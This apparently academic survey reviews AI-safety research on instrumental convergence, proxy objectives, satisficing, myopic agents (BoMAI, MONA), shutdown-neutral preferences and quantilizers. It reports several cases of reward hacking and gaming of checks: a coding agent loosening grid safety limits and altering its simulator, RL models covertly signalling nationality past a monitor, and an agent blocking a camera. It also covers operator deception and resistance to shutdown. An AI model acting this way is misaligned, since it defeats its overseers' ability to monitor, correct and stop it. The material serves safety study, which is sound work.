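Two further papers criticise the informal thesis that the theorems were meant to support. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an instrumentally rational agent need not preserve its goals, which contradicts one item on Bostrom's list and one of Gallow's biases. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means, and finds that neither accounts based on probability nor those based on "fit" support a dangerous form of convergence.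 Both objections mostly do not apply to the theorems on resources and shutdown, because the agents in those theorems cannot change their goals and "optimal" has an exact meaning.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Developers give an AI a *proxy*, a goal that only approximates what they want, rather than a goal picked at random. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) start from this more realistic situation in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*.

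In the model, the designer's true preferences give every outcome a score between −1 and 1. These preferences are too complicated to write down, so the designer supplies a proxy, such as a handwritten test or a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of outcomes. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and adopts the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

The proxy in this model is *consequentialist*, meaning it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. A designer could instead score the actions directly, for example by training the AI to imitate people. Consequentialist rewards are attractive because a designer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. Their drawback is that they also leave the choice of method to the AI. In the model, the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment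 and cannot correct it later.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing an AI that lacks skill with a highly skilled one that lacks information about what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and lies there. They call the average score of the best such uninformed policy the *contemporary value*, V₀. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal might instead rearrange the world until its camera images score well on some meaningless function. The average score from the best such uninformed goal is the *primordial value*, V̄. They assume that V̄ is close to zero and that V₀ is well above it.

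Performance is catastrophic if the average score falls below a threshold V† between the two. This definition covers far more than human extinction. If V† equaled V₀, any average score below the fallen robot's would count as catastrophic.

A more practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards fewer outages and code that passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when sensor readings cross a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes raise both the proxy score and the risk of a disastrous blackout. Random changes to the code would be much less dangerous because engineers would almost always catch them. A designer who noticed this trick could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are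 too many possible tricks to list in advance.

### How much information does a safe proxy need?

Their Theorem 1 puts a minimum on the information about the true preferences that the proxy must contain if the agent is to reach the threshold on average:

I ≥ (1 / *p*) × D(V† ‖ *q*)

The designer's message to the agent must be at least I bits long. The quantity *p* is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about the most *attainable* outcome, averaged over all the environments it might face. The comparison value *q* is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the scores that an uninformed goal produces. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which here measures how different a coin that lands heads with probability V† is from one that lands heads with probability *q*.

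With a threshold of 0.5 and a comparison value of 0.01:

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

The table shows what happens to the minimum when the two inputs change:

| Comparison value | Divergence | Minimum if *p* is one in a million | Minimum if *p* is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.21 bits | 0.21 million bits | 0.21 trillion bits |
| 0.01 | 2.33 bits | 2.3 million bits | 2.3 trillion bits |
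| 0.0001 | 5.64 bits | 5.6 million bits | 5.6 trillion bits |

Making the comparison value a hundred times smaller, from 0.01 to 0.0001, little more than doubles the minimum. Making the best outcome a million times harder to attain multiplies the minimum by a million. In this illustration, the argument depends almost entirely on how attainable the best outcome is, which the theorem takes as an input.

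A choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit. A designer using only such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them in the easier case, which a large company could collect. The harder case would take at least 2.3 trillion, or nearly 290 from every person alive. A designer could also use other sources, such as written text. At about 290 gigabytes, 2.3 trillion bits of data would fit on a laptop, but the theorem counts only information about people's preferences.

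Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case that explains the division by *p*. Suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups and only one group will be within the agent's reach, so each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The designer doesn't know which group it will be. The agent will pick whatever outcome the proxy ranks highest in the attainable group, so the proxy needs a good chance of ranking a good outcome first in each group. If 1% of outcomes are good, raising that chance to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per group on average. Information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the total is at least about 2.3 million bits.

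Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be prohibitively large. In the coding example, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a good outcome usually takes much less information than describing it in full. If one outcome in a hundred is good, picking one out takes fewer than seven bits, however long its description is. It would take terabytes only if good outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

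According to the theorem, an agent with too little information about people's preferences will fall below the threshold on average, though not necessarily every time. Giving the agent the minimum information does not guarantee safety, because the theorem shows only that less is not enough.

### Can the agent generalise?

Theorem 1 assumes that an agent can't learn anything about the score of one outcome from the score of another. So an agent told that people dislike a blackout on Monday would have learned nothing about whether they dislike one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave a fuller treatment to later work.

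Their Theorem 2 takes a first step by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true score, while the scores of different groups remain independent. The formula is unchanged except that *p* now measures how attainable a whole group is. If "the grid runs normally" were one group, a capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in it, so *p* would be close to 1 and the minimum in the illustration would drop from millions of bits to about two.

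Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalisation would help so much. They consider a special case in which each policy leads to a single outcome with certainty, and the members of a group are either all attainable or all out of reach. A group is then no easier to reach than any one of its members, so *p* stays as small as before. But large groups seem unlikely to be all attainable or all out of reach, because an agent that can't produce one exact history of the grid, down to the last sensor reading, can presumably produce another that is just as good.

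A defender of the theorem would question whether such large groups exist. Two histories of the grid may look equally normal to the people rating them, even if the agent has loosened the safety limits in one. A capable maximiser will find the history that the raters wrongly put in the good group. The amount of information a safe proxy needs therefore depends on two things that Theorem 2 does not settle: how finely people's values divide the possible outcomes, and how well a learned proxy follows those divisions when an agent is searching for the proxy's mistakes.

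### Why a weaker agent can do better

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their Theorem 3 concerns an agent rewarded for a high proxy score but penalised for moving away from a starting mixture of policies. The mixture gives equal weight to all the policies that look best before anyone knows the environment or the true preferences. A number λ sets the *optimisation pressure*, which is how much the proxy score counts relative to the penalty.

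For any information budget, however small, there is some proxy within the budget and some positive λ with which the agent scores better on average than V₀. The theorem's main condition is that some policies in the starting mixture may turn out to be better than others.

As an invented example, suppose the mixture contains 10,000 policies. Of these, 5,000 are good, with a true score of 0.8 and a proxy score of 1, and 4,999 are poor, with a true score of 0.2 and a proxy score of 0. The last policy exploits a flaw in the proxy, so its proxy score is 10, but its true score is −1. Each policy's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of λ times its proxy score.

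| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of choosing the exploit | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 54% | −0.25 |
| 2 | over 99.9% | −1.00 |

At low pressure the agent shifts towards the thousands of good policies and hardly ever chooses the exploit. At high pressure the exploit's proxy score outweighs every other factor in its choice. The best average in the table comes with a 1.1% chance of the exploit, which would be far too high if the damage were permanent.

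Theorem 3 shows that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but it gives no method for finding them, and the improvement over V₀ may be tiny. Developers already use rough versions of the idea when they keep a language model close to a *base policy*, a trusted pattern of behaviour, or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works, which would remove the assumption that the proxy is fixed in advance.

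According to the paper, its results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. This claim is about objectives and doesn't establish how a trained model will behave. Developers often freeze a model after training. A frozen model may not be maximising anything, so the paper leaves open when one would be safe.

### A person with a veto

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid the dispute over random goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, people can cancel it before the agent has finished. Let X\* be what the agent expects to achieve if nobody intervenes, and *d* the loss it expects from intervention. The agent expects to achieve X\* − *d*. Since *d* grows with people's willingness to intervene, the agent does better if they are less willing. This holds for any such goal that does not itself require people to exist and do well.

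Clark also assumes that the agent sees no value in being corrected. An agent that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes might gain from their interventions, which would make *d* negative.

Clark replies to Gallow that the direction of this incentive doesn't depend on any probability distribution over goals. But the argument doesn't establish how strong the incentive is. Suppose a finished job is worth 100 points and there is a 2% chance that someone cancels it and the agent gets nothing. Removing that risk gains at most 2 points, so a scheme that would lose the agent more than 2 points isn't worth attempting. Clark accepts that the incentive may be negligible for a well-behaved agent, because people have little reason to intervene. Hardware failure also threatens any long job.

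Clark also gave the premises to eight leading AI models to see whether they would reach the conclusion by themselves. Six of the eight gave the complete argument in most of their attempts, and in 60 of the 79 answers the models stated that the agent had a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. The test shows that current models can work out the incentive, but Clark stresses that it doesn't show what goals any deployed system has.

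The paper exempts several kinds of agent from its argument. A satisficer or otherwise bounded agent may gain nothing once its score passes a threshold, so it may never have a reason to take the veto into account. The same is true of a *myopic* agent, which gives no weight to results after a short period, if that period ends before the goal could be completed. Clark adds that the exemption doesn't cover every satisficer, because the results on retargetable agents apply to some decision rules that do not maximise.

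## Can the goal be bounded in amount, time and place?

Clark's exemptions cover agents that can get enough of what they want and agents that look only a short way ahead. Both exemptions depend on limits in the goal itself, and researchers have designed agents of each kind. Limiting the goal to one place achieves the least, though it seems simplest, because the agent can still use means from anywhere to bring about a result there. In Bostrom's example, an AI that cares only about its home planet still has reasons to send out probes.

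*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a case closer to real software. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), an agent learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that arrives at one computer, so the goal covers very little space. But people control that number. An agent that took over the world and neutralised everyone who might interfere could give itself the maximum reward for as long as it ran. Cohen and colleagues call this "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". To prevent it, a designer has to make actions far from the computer that receives the reward useless to the agent, by changing either how much reward it seeks or how far ahead it looks.

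### Aiming for a number instead of a maximum

The SatisfIA research project designs agents that don't maximise anything about the world. Each agent is given a number, its *aspiration*, and has to act so that the expected total of some quantity equals that number. An agent told to get five apples on average would fail if it averaged five thousand, whereas a satisficer told to get at least five would succeed.

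In the project's own example, an agent at home wants apples from a market that sells them in packs of three. If it walks, it always gets there. If it takes public transport, it has a two-in-three chance of arriving before the market closes. At the market it can buy one pack or two. The agent starts by working out the lowest and highest average that each choice allows:

| Choice | Lowest average | Highest average |
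|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Walk | 3 | 6 |

Suppose the agent aspires to get one apple on average. No single choice gives that average, so the agent chooses randomly between one that falls short and one that overshoots. It could stay at home half the time and otherwise take public transport, planning to buy a single pack. The average is then ½ × ⅔ × 3 = 1. After each step the agent adjusts its aspiration to its new situation, so at the market it aims for three apples. SatisfIA proves that this procedure meets any aspiration between the lowest and highest possible averages if the agent's model of the world is correct.

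This agent always comes home with either no apples or three, never one. That is harmless with apples, but SatisfIA gives an alarming example in which people ask an AI to restore the average temperature of the pre-industrial climate. The AI could crudely hit that average by choosing at random, with the right odds, between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. To avoid this, the project has the agent look for intermediate actions at every step and suggests further rules to reduce the spread of results.

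*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the guarantee to several quantities at once. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than €1 each. The aspiration can also be a list of events with acceptable probabilities, such as at least a 95% chance of success and at most a 1% chance of a fire.

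The main attraction is that many plans will hit a given average, while usually only one or a handful will maximise a quantity. The designer can therefore ask for a plan that is also cautious. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions close to a trusted default policy, and avoiding situations from which the agent *could* throw its surroundings into disorder. They advise against minimising a score for such dangers outright, since that would bring back the extreme optimisation they want to avoid. Their agent would only tend to choose the safer actions. They count some randomness as a safeguard, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

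An aspiration would stop the broomstick from fetching buckets endlessly. If it were told to make the chance of a full cauldron exactly 95%, it would have no reason to raise that chance to 96%. This removes the initiative that comes from always seeking a slightly better score. But the broomstick could still flood the workshop, as a satisficer could, so preventing that depends entirely on the added safety criteria. A demanding aspiration, such as a stable climate, may also be impossible to meet without large-scale action.

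The method also involves a search that Arbital advised designers not to run at all. To find the lowest and highest possible averages, the agent works out what a minimiser and a maximiser would do, although it then does not follow the result. The guarantee also requires a finite model with known probabilities, in which no situation recurs. SatisfIA assumes that programmers write the decision procedure by hand instead of letting it emerge from training, which rules out an agent that is a single large neural network. Dima and colleagues think that learning could supply the necessary estimates in more complicated settings, and they report encouraging preliminary results for a single quantity.

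### Goals where too much is as bad as too little

Living things offer another model of a bounded goal. A body keeps its temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow ranges, and it suffers from an excess as much as from a shortage. This is called *homeostasis*. The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues in an essay that AI systems should have several goals of this sort. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta quote the essay's abstract in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*. Each of these goals has a best range instead of room for endless improvement, so an extreme action gains little and may do harm by the goal's own standard.

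A homeostatic goal removes the reason to keep accumulating one thing. But a maximiser with such a goal could still keep trying to make success more certain, like Bostrom's AI with its 32 paperclips. Having several goals helps mainly because working further on one that is already secure leaves less time for the others. The AI's remaining initiative would therefore go into protecting the balance from disturbances, including those caused by people.

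### Can language models hold a balance?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether large language models (LLMs) keep to bounded goals over a long run. They used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each step a model read the rules, the current numbers and the full history of its actions and rewards, then replied with one or two whole numbers. Every run lasted 100 steps, and each model had ten runs in each of four environments:

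- *Sustainability*: harvest a resource that regrows faster when more of it remains.
- *One homeostatic goal*: keep a level near its target while random changes push it up and down.
- *Two homeostatic goals*: do the same for two independent levels.
- *Diminishing returns*: divide up to ten units of effort per step between two totals, where each further unit adds less reward and an imbalance costs points.

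Both models handled the single homeostatic goal well. With two goals, they often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then drove one level far past its target. The worst published run came from GPT-4o mini. Goal A stayed close to its target in the published rows, while goal B ran away. The penalty in this table follows from the paper's formula, which charges ten points for every unit of deviation once a level is more than ten units off:

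| Step | Units added to B | B's distance above target | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 | 240 |
| 26 | 20 | 284 | 2,840 |
| 35 | 35 | 418 | 4,180 |
| 44 | 75 | 871 | 8,710 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 | 109,840 |

The model earned one point per unit added. At step 99 it gained 325 points this way but lost more than a hundred thousand. To avoid the loss, it only had to enter zero and wait for B to drift down.

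In the diminishing-returns environment, Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run by dividing its effort fairly evenly. From step 11 it gave all ten units to the first total at every published step. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. By the paper's formulas, the last step earned less than one point of harvest reward and incurred a 460-point penalty for imbalance. An explicit hint about balancing improved the results, but some runs still failed. In the sustainability environment, Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too greedily. GPT-4o mini did the opposite, letting the resource grow to its limit and then harvesting two, three and four units in a repeating cycle.

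Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected runs and the raw logs but no overall failure rates, so the paper is better evidence of how these models fail than of how often. They offer several possible explanations. A model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions instead of consulting the instructions, or it may default to maximising when it is unsure. Its training may have added different rewards together in a way that allows it to neglect one of them. Long repetition may also push its internal state towards erratic behaviour. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract favours the copying explanation but leaves open why the failures occur only with several objectives.

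The accelerating run fits the copying explanation well. Between steps 31 and 35 the model added 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 units to B, which is an easy series to continue. The run fits badly with the idea that the model was maximising its reward, because a reward maximiser would have stopped. BioBlue is therefore weak evidence for the broomstick's kind of initiative, in which extreme action serves the target. It is better evidence for the more ordinary danger that a model given a clear, bounded goal can pursue it correctly for forty steps and then stop pursuing it.

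Related tests suggest that the problem depends partly on the model. In a simulated fishery, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fish stock alive for the full twelve months. GPT-4o mini and many smaller models typically took over 70% of the stock in the first harvest and ran out of fish within a month or two. In *SimulCost* (2026), language models chose settings for physics simulations, with instructions saying that each attempt added to the cost. Experts who read the logs found cases where a model reached the required accuracy early but kept looking for the best possible answer. Neither test repeats BioBlue's design, but these SimulCost cases show the same difficulty stopping at "enough" in more practical work.

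### An agent that cares only about the present episode

Cohen and colleagues limit the goal in time. Their Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, works in *episodes*, each with a fixed maximum number of steps. At each step it prints text on a screen, and a human operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The computer and the operator share a sealed room. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

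The safety argument runs as follows:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to raise the reward in the current episode.
2. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the door opens.
3. By then it has already received every reward for that episode.
4. So no change in the outside world can help it get what it wants.

The second step is why the episodes need to be sealed. Suppose an episode lasted a day and the agent had an internet connection. Even if it cared nothing about the next day, it could hire someone in the morning to break in and type in perfect rewards all afternoon.

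BoMAI has to learn how its world works, so a human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes. The mentor is more likely to do so when BoMAI expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's turns become rare, that BoMAI's predictions become accurate for the actions it actually takes, and that in the long run it earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. These proofs assume that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true description of the world, which requires a set of hypotheses so large that nobody could run the algorithm.

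Cohen and colleagues themselves point out a gap in the four-step argument. BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, not the number the operator typed. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later altered the memory. If nobody had ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs would fit all the evidence so far.

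To favour the safe belief, the design charges hypotheses for memory. BoMAI can use unlimited memory to work out what happens *between* episodes, but a hypothesis that needs ℓ cells of memory *during* an episode starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, ten extra cells make a hypothesis ten billion times less likely at the start. Tracking the room should take less memory than tracking the room and the outside world together. A hypothesis is *benign* if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode have caused. The main safety result, Theorem 5, is:

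lim(β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI's leading hypothesis is always benign) = 1

The proof combines two claims. With a small enough β, the leading hypothesis will probably end up using no more memory than a true description of the world. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign uses more memory than that. If both claims hold, the leading hypothesis must be benign. The assumption rests on an intuition and a modest observation that, among successful game-playing programs, those for larger environments used more memory.

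The theorem therefore guarantees safety eventually and with high probability, but does not specify when it begins. A stronger memory penalty also favours hypotheses that are too simple, so BoMAI would presumably need more experience before it predicted well. The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

If the assumptions hold, BoMAI has no reason to act on the outside world on its own initiative, whether by gathering resources or by preventing a later shutdown. It still has reasons to take initiative inside the sealed room. For example, an operator who asks for a cancer treatment will reward a convincing answer, even if it is wrong. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to deceive operators at times but don't consider this dangerous, since people can discover the error and ask better questions next time, for instance by asking for the best case against a proposal. That is reasonable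 for a faulty proof, but less so for advice that the operator takes out of the room and people act on before they find the error.

### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

Few companies would put a useful agent in a sealed room. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the horizon much further, to a single action, so that the agent can work in an ordinary setting. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary RL strengthens an action according to all the reward that follows it:

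r(now) + γ r(next step) + γ² r(step after that) + …

Here γ is the discount rate. MONA strengthens an action according to only two numbers, both of which belong to the present step:

r(now) + approval(now)

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. This is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a sequence of actions that its designer wouldn't want.

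Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ordinary RL with MONA in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model, but its code was poor and did worse on a separate set of good tests.

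In the second environment, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide each one from the rewritten text alone. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary RL model learned to avoid the penalty by signalling nationality through the tone of its summaries. It praised the low debt ratio of a Welsh teacher whose expenses nearly equalled her income, but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had very little money to spare. When the researchers switched the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's results fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

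The third environment was a simple grid in which the agent had to push one box into a hole, and the run ended when a camera detected the box dropping in. An agent trained with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the job well, but even with a lot of error, some horizons gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

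Ordinary RL and MONA received the same rewards in these comparisons but differed in whether a later step's success could reinforce an earlier step. The approval must also be based on a prediction rather than on observed results. In one variant of the loan test, the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made. The model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the hacking returned.

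An airport assistant trained by ordinary RL over thousands of trips could learn to send false fault reports, because a delayed plane later earns it the reward for boarding. Under MONA, the report would have to look like a good idea to the overseer when the assistant sent it. So MONA removes the incentive for schemes that pay off in a way the overseer can't follow. It leaves three kinds of initiative:

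- A single action can still be harmful and well rewarded. In the programming test, the model could simply list the expected answers in its code.
- An overseer may approve of a far-reaching plan, and the agent will then learn it.
- A model may bring bad habits from earlier training, which MONA doesn't reward but needn't erase.

In a matching result, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive at each step to influence its current reward and approval, but none to influence later ones. It may therefore try to mislead the overseer now, but it has no incentive to prepare to mislead the overseer later. The designer also has to keep each step small enough that no single step can do serious damage, and for a very capable agent that could be very small.

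MONA's drawback is that it makes agents miss good ideas that people don't recognise in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts thought was a blunder but that later proved brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would struggle to learn such a move, since no overseer would have approved it. Such an agent can still outperform humans, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but it will almost always earn less of the official reward than an agent trained with ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues thought monitoring was enough for the systems of early 2025, so they didn't recommend MONA for them. They argued that developers would need it once agents could find harmful strategies that no monitor would catch.

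### No preference about how long to run

An agent usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because staying on gives it more time to pursue its goal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed removing that reason while letting the agent care about results at any distance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the central condition, *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). Under POST, the agent prefers one possible history to another only if both have the same length.

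Suppose a coin-collecting agent prefers five coins to three in a long run, and three to two in a short one, but has no preference between any long run and any short run. This differs from being *indifferent* between them, which would mean rating them exactly equal. An indifferent agent would prefer the long run if one coin were added to it. Under POST, the extra coin creates no preference, because the two runs still have different lengths.

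Now suppose the agent could spend one coin to make shutdown less likely. It would end up with two coins instead of three in a short run, and four instead of five in a long run. If it judges the offer separately for each length, it has no reason to accept, because it ends up with one coin fewer either way. A normal maximiser would accept, because a better chance of the long run is worth giving up one coin.

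Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in *gridworlds*, simple computer environments made of squares. The agent collects coins and can step on a button that delays its own shutdown. Its training reward, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories), is smaller when the agent keeps choosing the same run length. The researchers scored agents on *neutrality* and *usefulness*. Neutrality is highest when the agent brings about each possible length equally often. Usefulness compares the coins it collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. When there are two possible lengths, an agent that scores well on both measures presses the button about half the time and collects coins efficiently whether or not it has pressed it.

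POST removes one important kind of initiative, which is resisting shutdown to gain more time. It does not limit what the agent tries to achieve within a run. An agent that wants as many coins as possible during a long run still has reasons to take other people's coins, and it may do a great deal of damage before anyone presses the off switch. POST therefore helps keep people able to shut the agent down, but someone still has to notice the damage and do so.

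A gridworld also leaves out most of what makes shutdown difficult for a language model, such as doubt about who sent the instruction. An agent that ignores a shutdown message may be resisting its operator, or it may reasonably suspect that an outsider sent it. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which lists Thornley among its contacts, separates these cases by inserting a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work and giving the agent a way to check the request's signature. Some agents said they carried on because their task took priority, which is the motive that POST would remove.

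## Can an AI be made to optimise less hard?

An agent under POST may still try to get as many coins as it can, and a MONA agent still looks for the action with the highest combined score. Mild optimisation would change this directly, by having the agent settle for an adequate plan. *Mild optimization*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes such an agent as one that doesn't try to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

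*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, describes the intuition behind this hope, which is that an AI has to search harder to find a way to cheat than to find the behaviour its designers want. This is plausible for elaborate schemes but doubtful for simple ones, since a coding agent may find it easier to delete a failing test than to fix the bug.

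### A threshold lets extreme plans through

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score passes a threshold. If the airport assistant's threshold is 900, the train is unacceptable at 890 and the taxi is acceptable at 930. But the false fault report is also acceptable, at 980, and the rule doesn't favour the taxi over it. If the assistant takes the first acceptable plan it finds, safety depends on the order in which it searches. Lowering the threshold would make the train acceptable but wouldn't rule out the false report.

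The second fault is that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a satisficer that can rewrite its own code. A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected score and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the expected score is at least as high if a maximiser does the job. If the job is complicated and the rewrite is simple, becoming a maximiser is an easy way to pass the threshold.

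A reader's comment under the post describes a case in which a satisficer's only acceptable choice is to rewrite itself as a maximiser. Sally the satisficer wants an average of at least nine paperclips from a game show. The host tosses a coin, and if Sally loses she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can turn down and get ten instead. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her average would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would turn it down and average ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she can meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

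Other readers replied that Sally could decide in advance to refuse the nine, without rewriting herself. She could, but she would then be acting as a maximiser anyway. A better objection is that the post's title overstates the argument, since a satisficer whose present plan is already acceptable is indifferent between acceptable plans and has no reason to become a maximiser. But this indifference offers little protection. *Mild optimization* points out that a satisficer is as willing to build a maximiser as to build another satisficer, so its mildness may not survive its own decisions. It may not even need to rewrite itself. If it writes a small program to finish the job, it can make the program take the top-ranked option as easily as a random good one.

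Some of Armstrong's readers suggested a utility function that stops rising at nine paperclips. An AI with that function is a maximiser with a capped score, and it has the same reason to keep checking as Bostrom's AI with its 32 paperclips.

Researchers have since applied satisficing to language models, but in a form that still maximises the main target. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that maximises one quality of a reply, such as helpfulness, while others, such as harmlessness, only have to pass a threshold. In a preliminary test on a harmlessness scale from −36 to 0, GPT-4 judged over 90% of the replies that scored −12 or more to be harmless. Such a threshold is useful for a chatbot, but within that limit the system still searches as hard as before for the most helpful reply.

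### Choosing at random from the best few

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that also settles which acceptable plan to take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes the *quantilizer* as a compromise between a person and a maximiser. It needs a base policy, such as a record of what human travel agents do and how often, and a fraction *q*. It then works as follows:

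1. List the plans that the base policy might produce, with the probability of each.
2. Rank them by expected score.
3. Keep plans from the top of the list until their probabilities add up to *q*.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under the base policy.

If the last plan to be kept would take the total past *q*, only part of its probability counts.

Suppose that human agents order a taxi for 30% of trips, book the train for almost all the rest, and send a false fault report once in a million trips. The table shows what a quantilizer does with the same three plans:

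| Fraction kept (*q*) | False report | Taxi | Train | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (copies the base policy) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 30% | 70% | 902 |
| 50% | 1 in 500,000 | 60% | 40% | 914 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 0 | 930 |
| 0.0001% | always | 0 | 0 | 980 |

If the assistant picks at random from the top 1% of ordinary plans, it gets nearly all the benefit of choosing well among them, but narrowing the cutoff to the top one in a million effectively makes it a maximiser.

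The safety guarantee follows from step 4. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* under the base policy and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping only a fraction *q* of the total and rescaling it to 100% multiplies each surviving probability by 1/*q*, so no plan can become more than 1/*q* times as likely:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that plan *a* does, which is zero or more. Then:

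Σ *Q*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) × *c*(*a*)

A quantilizer that keeps the best fraction *q* of its base policy's actions does at most 1/*q* times the base policy's expected harm. Keeping the best 10% therefore allows at most ten times as much expected harm, and keeping the best 1% at most a hundred times. The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is or write it down. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on every possible harm achieves a higher expected score.

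The guarantee also partly answers Armstrong's argument. MIRI points out that handing the job to a maximiser needn't be a good way to quantilize, though it may be a good way to satisfice. A quantilizer will hardly ever do this if its base policy hardly ever would. The protection depends on the base policy, so an engineer who routinely runs an optimisation program to finish a job would be a poor model for an AI that is supposed never to do so.

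### What happens over many decisions?

In the table, a 1% quantilizer sends the false report in at most one trip in 10,000. Over 1,000 trips, the chance of at least one false report is therefore at most 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, compared with about 0.1% for human agents. That might be acceptable for delayed planes, but a guarantee of "at most about 10%" would be of very little use if the one-in-a-million event were an irreversible disaster.

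The risk is greater when harm comes from a combination of decisions. If a disaster requires two particular choices, and the agent quantilizes each at 1%, both can become 100 times as likely and the combination can become 10,000 times as likely. Taylor gives the example of an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, with a base policy that does each half the time. Another computer records the trades as 0s and 1s and, after a million of them, runs the record as a program. No single trade looks unusual, but the sequence could be the code for a dangerous AI.

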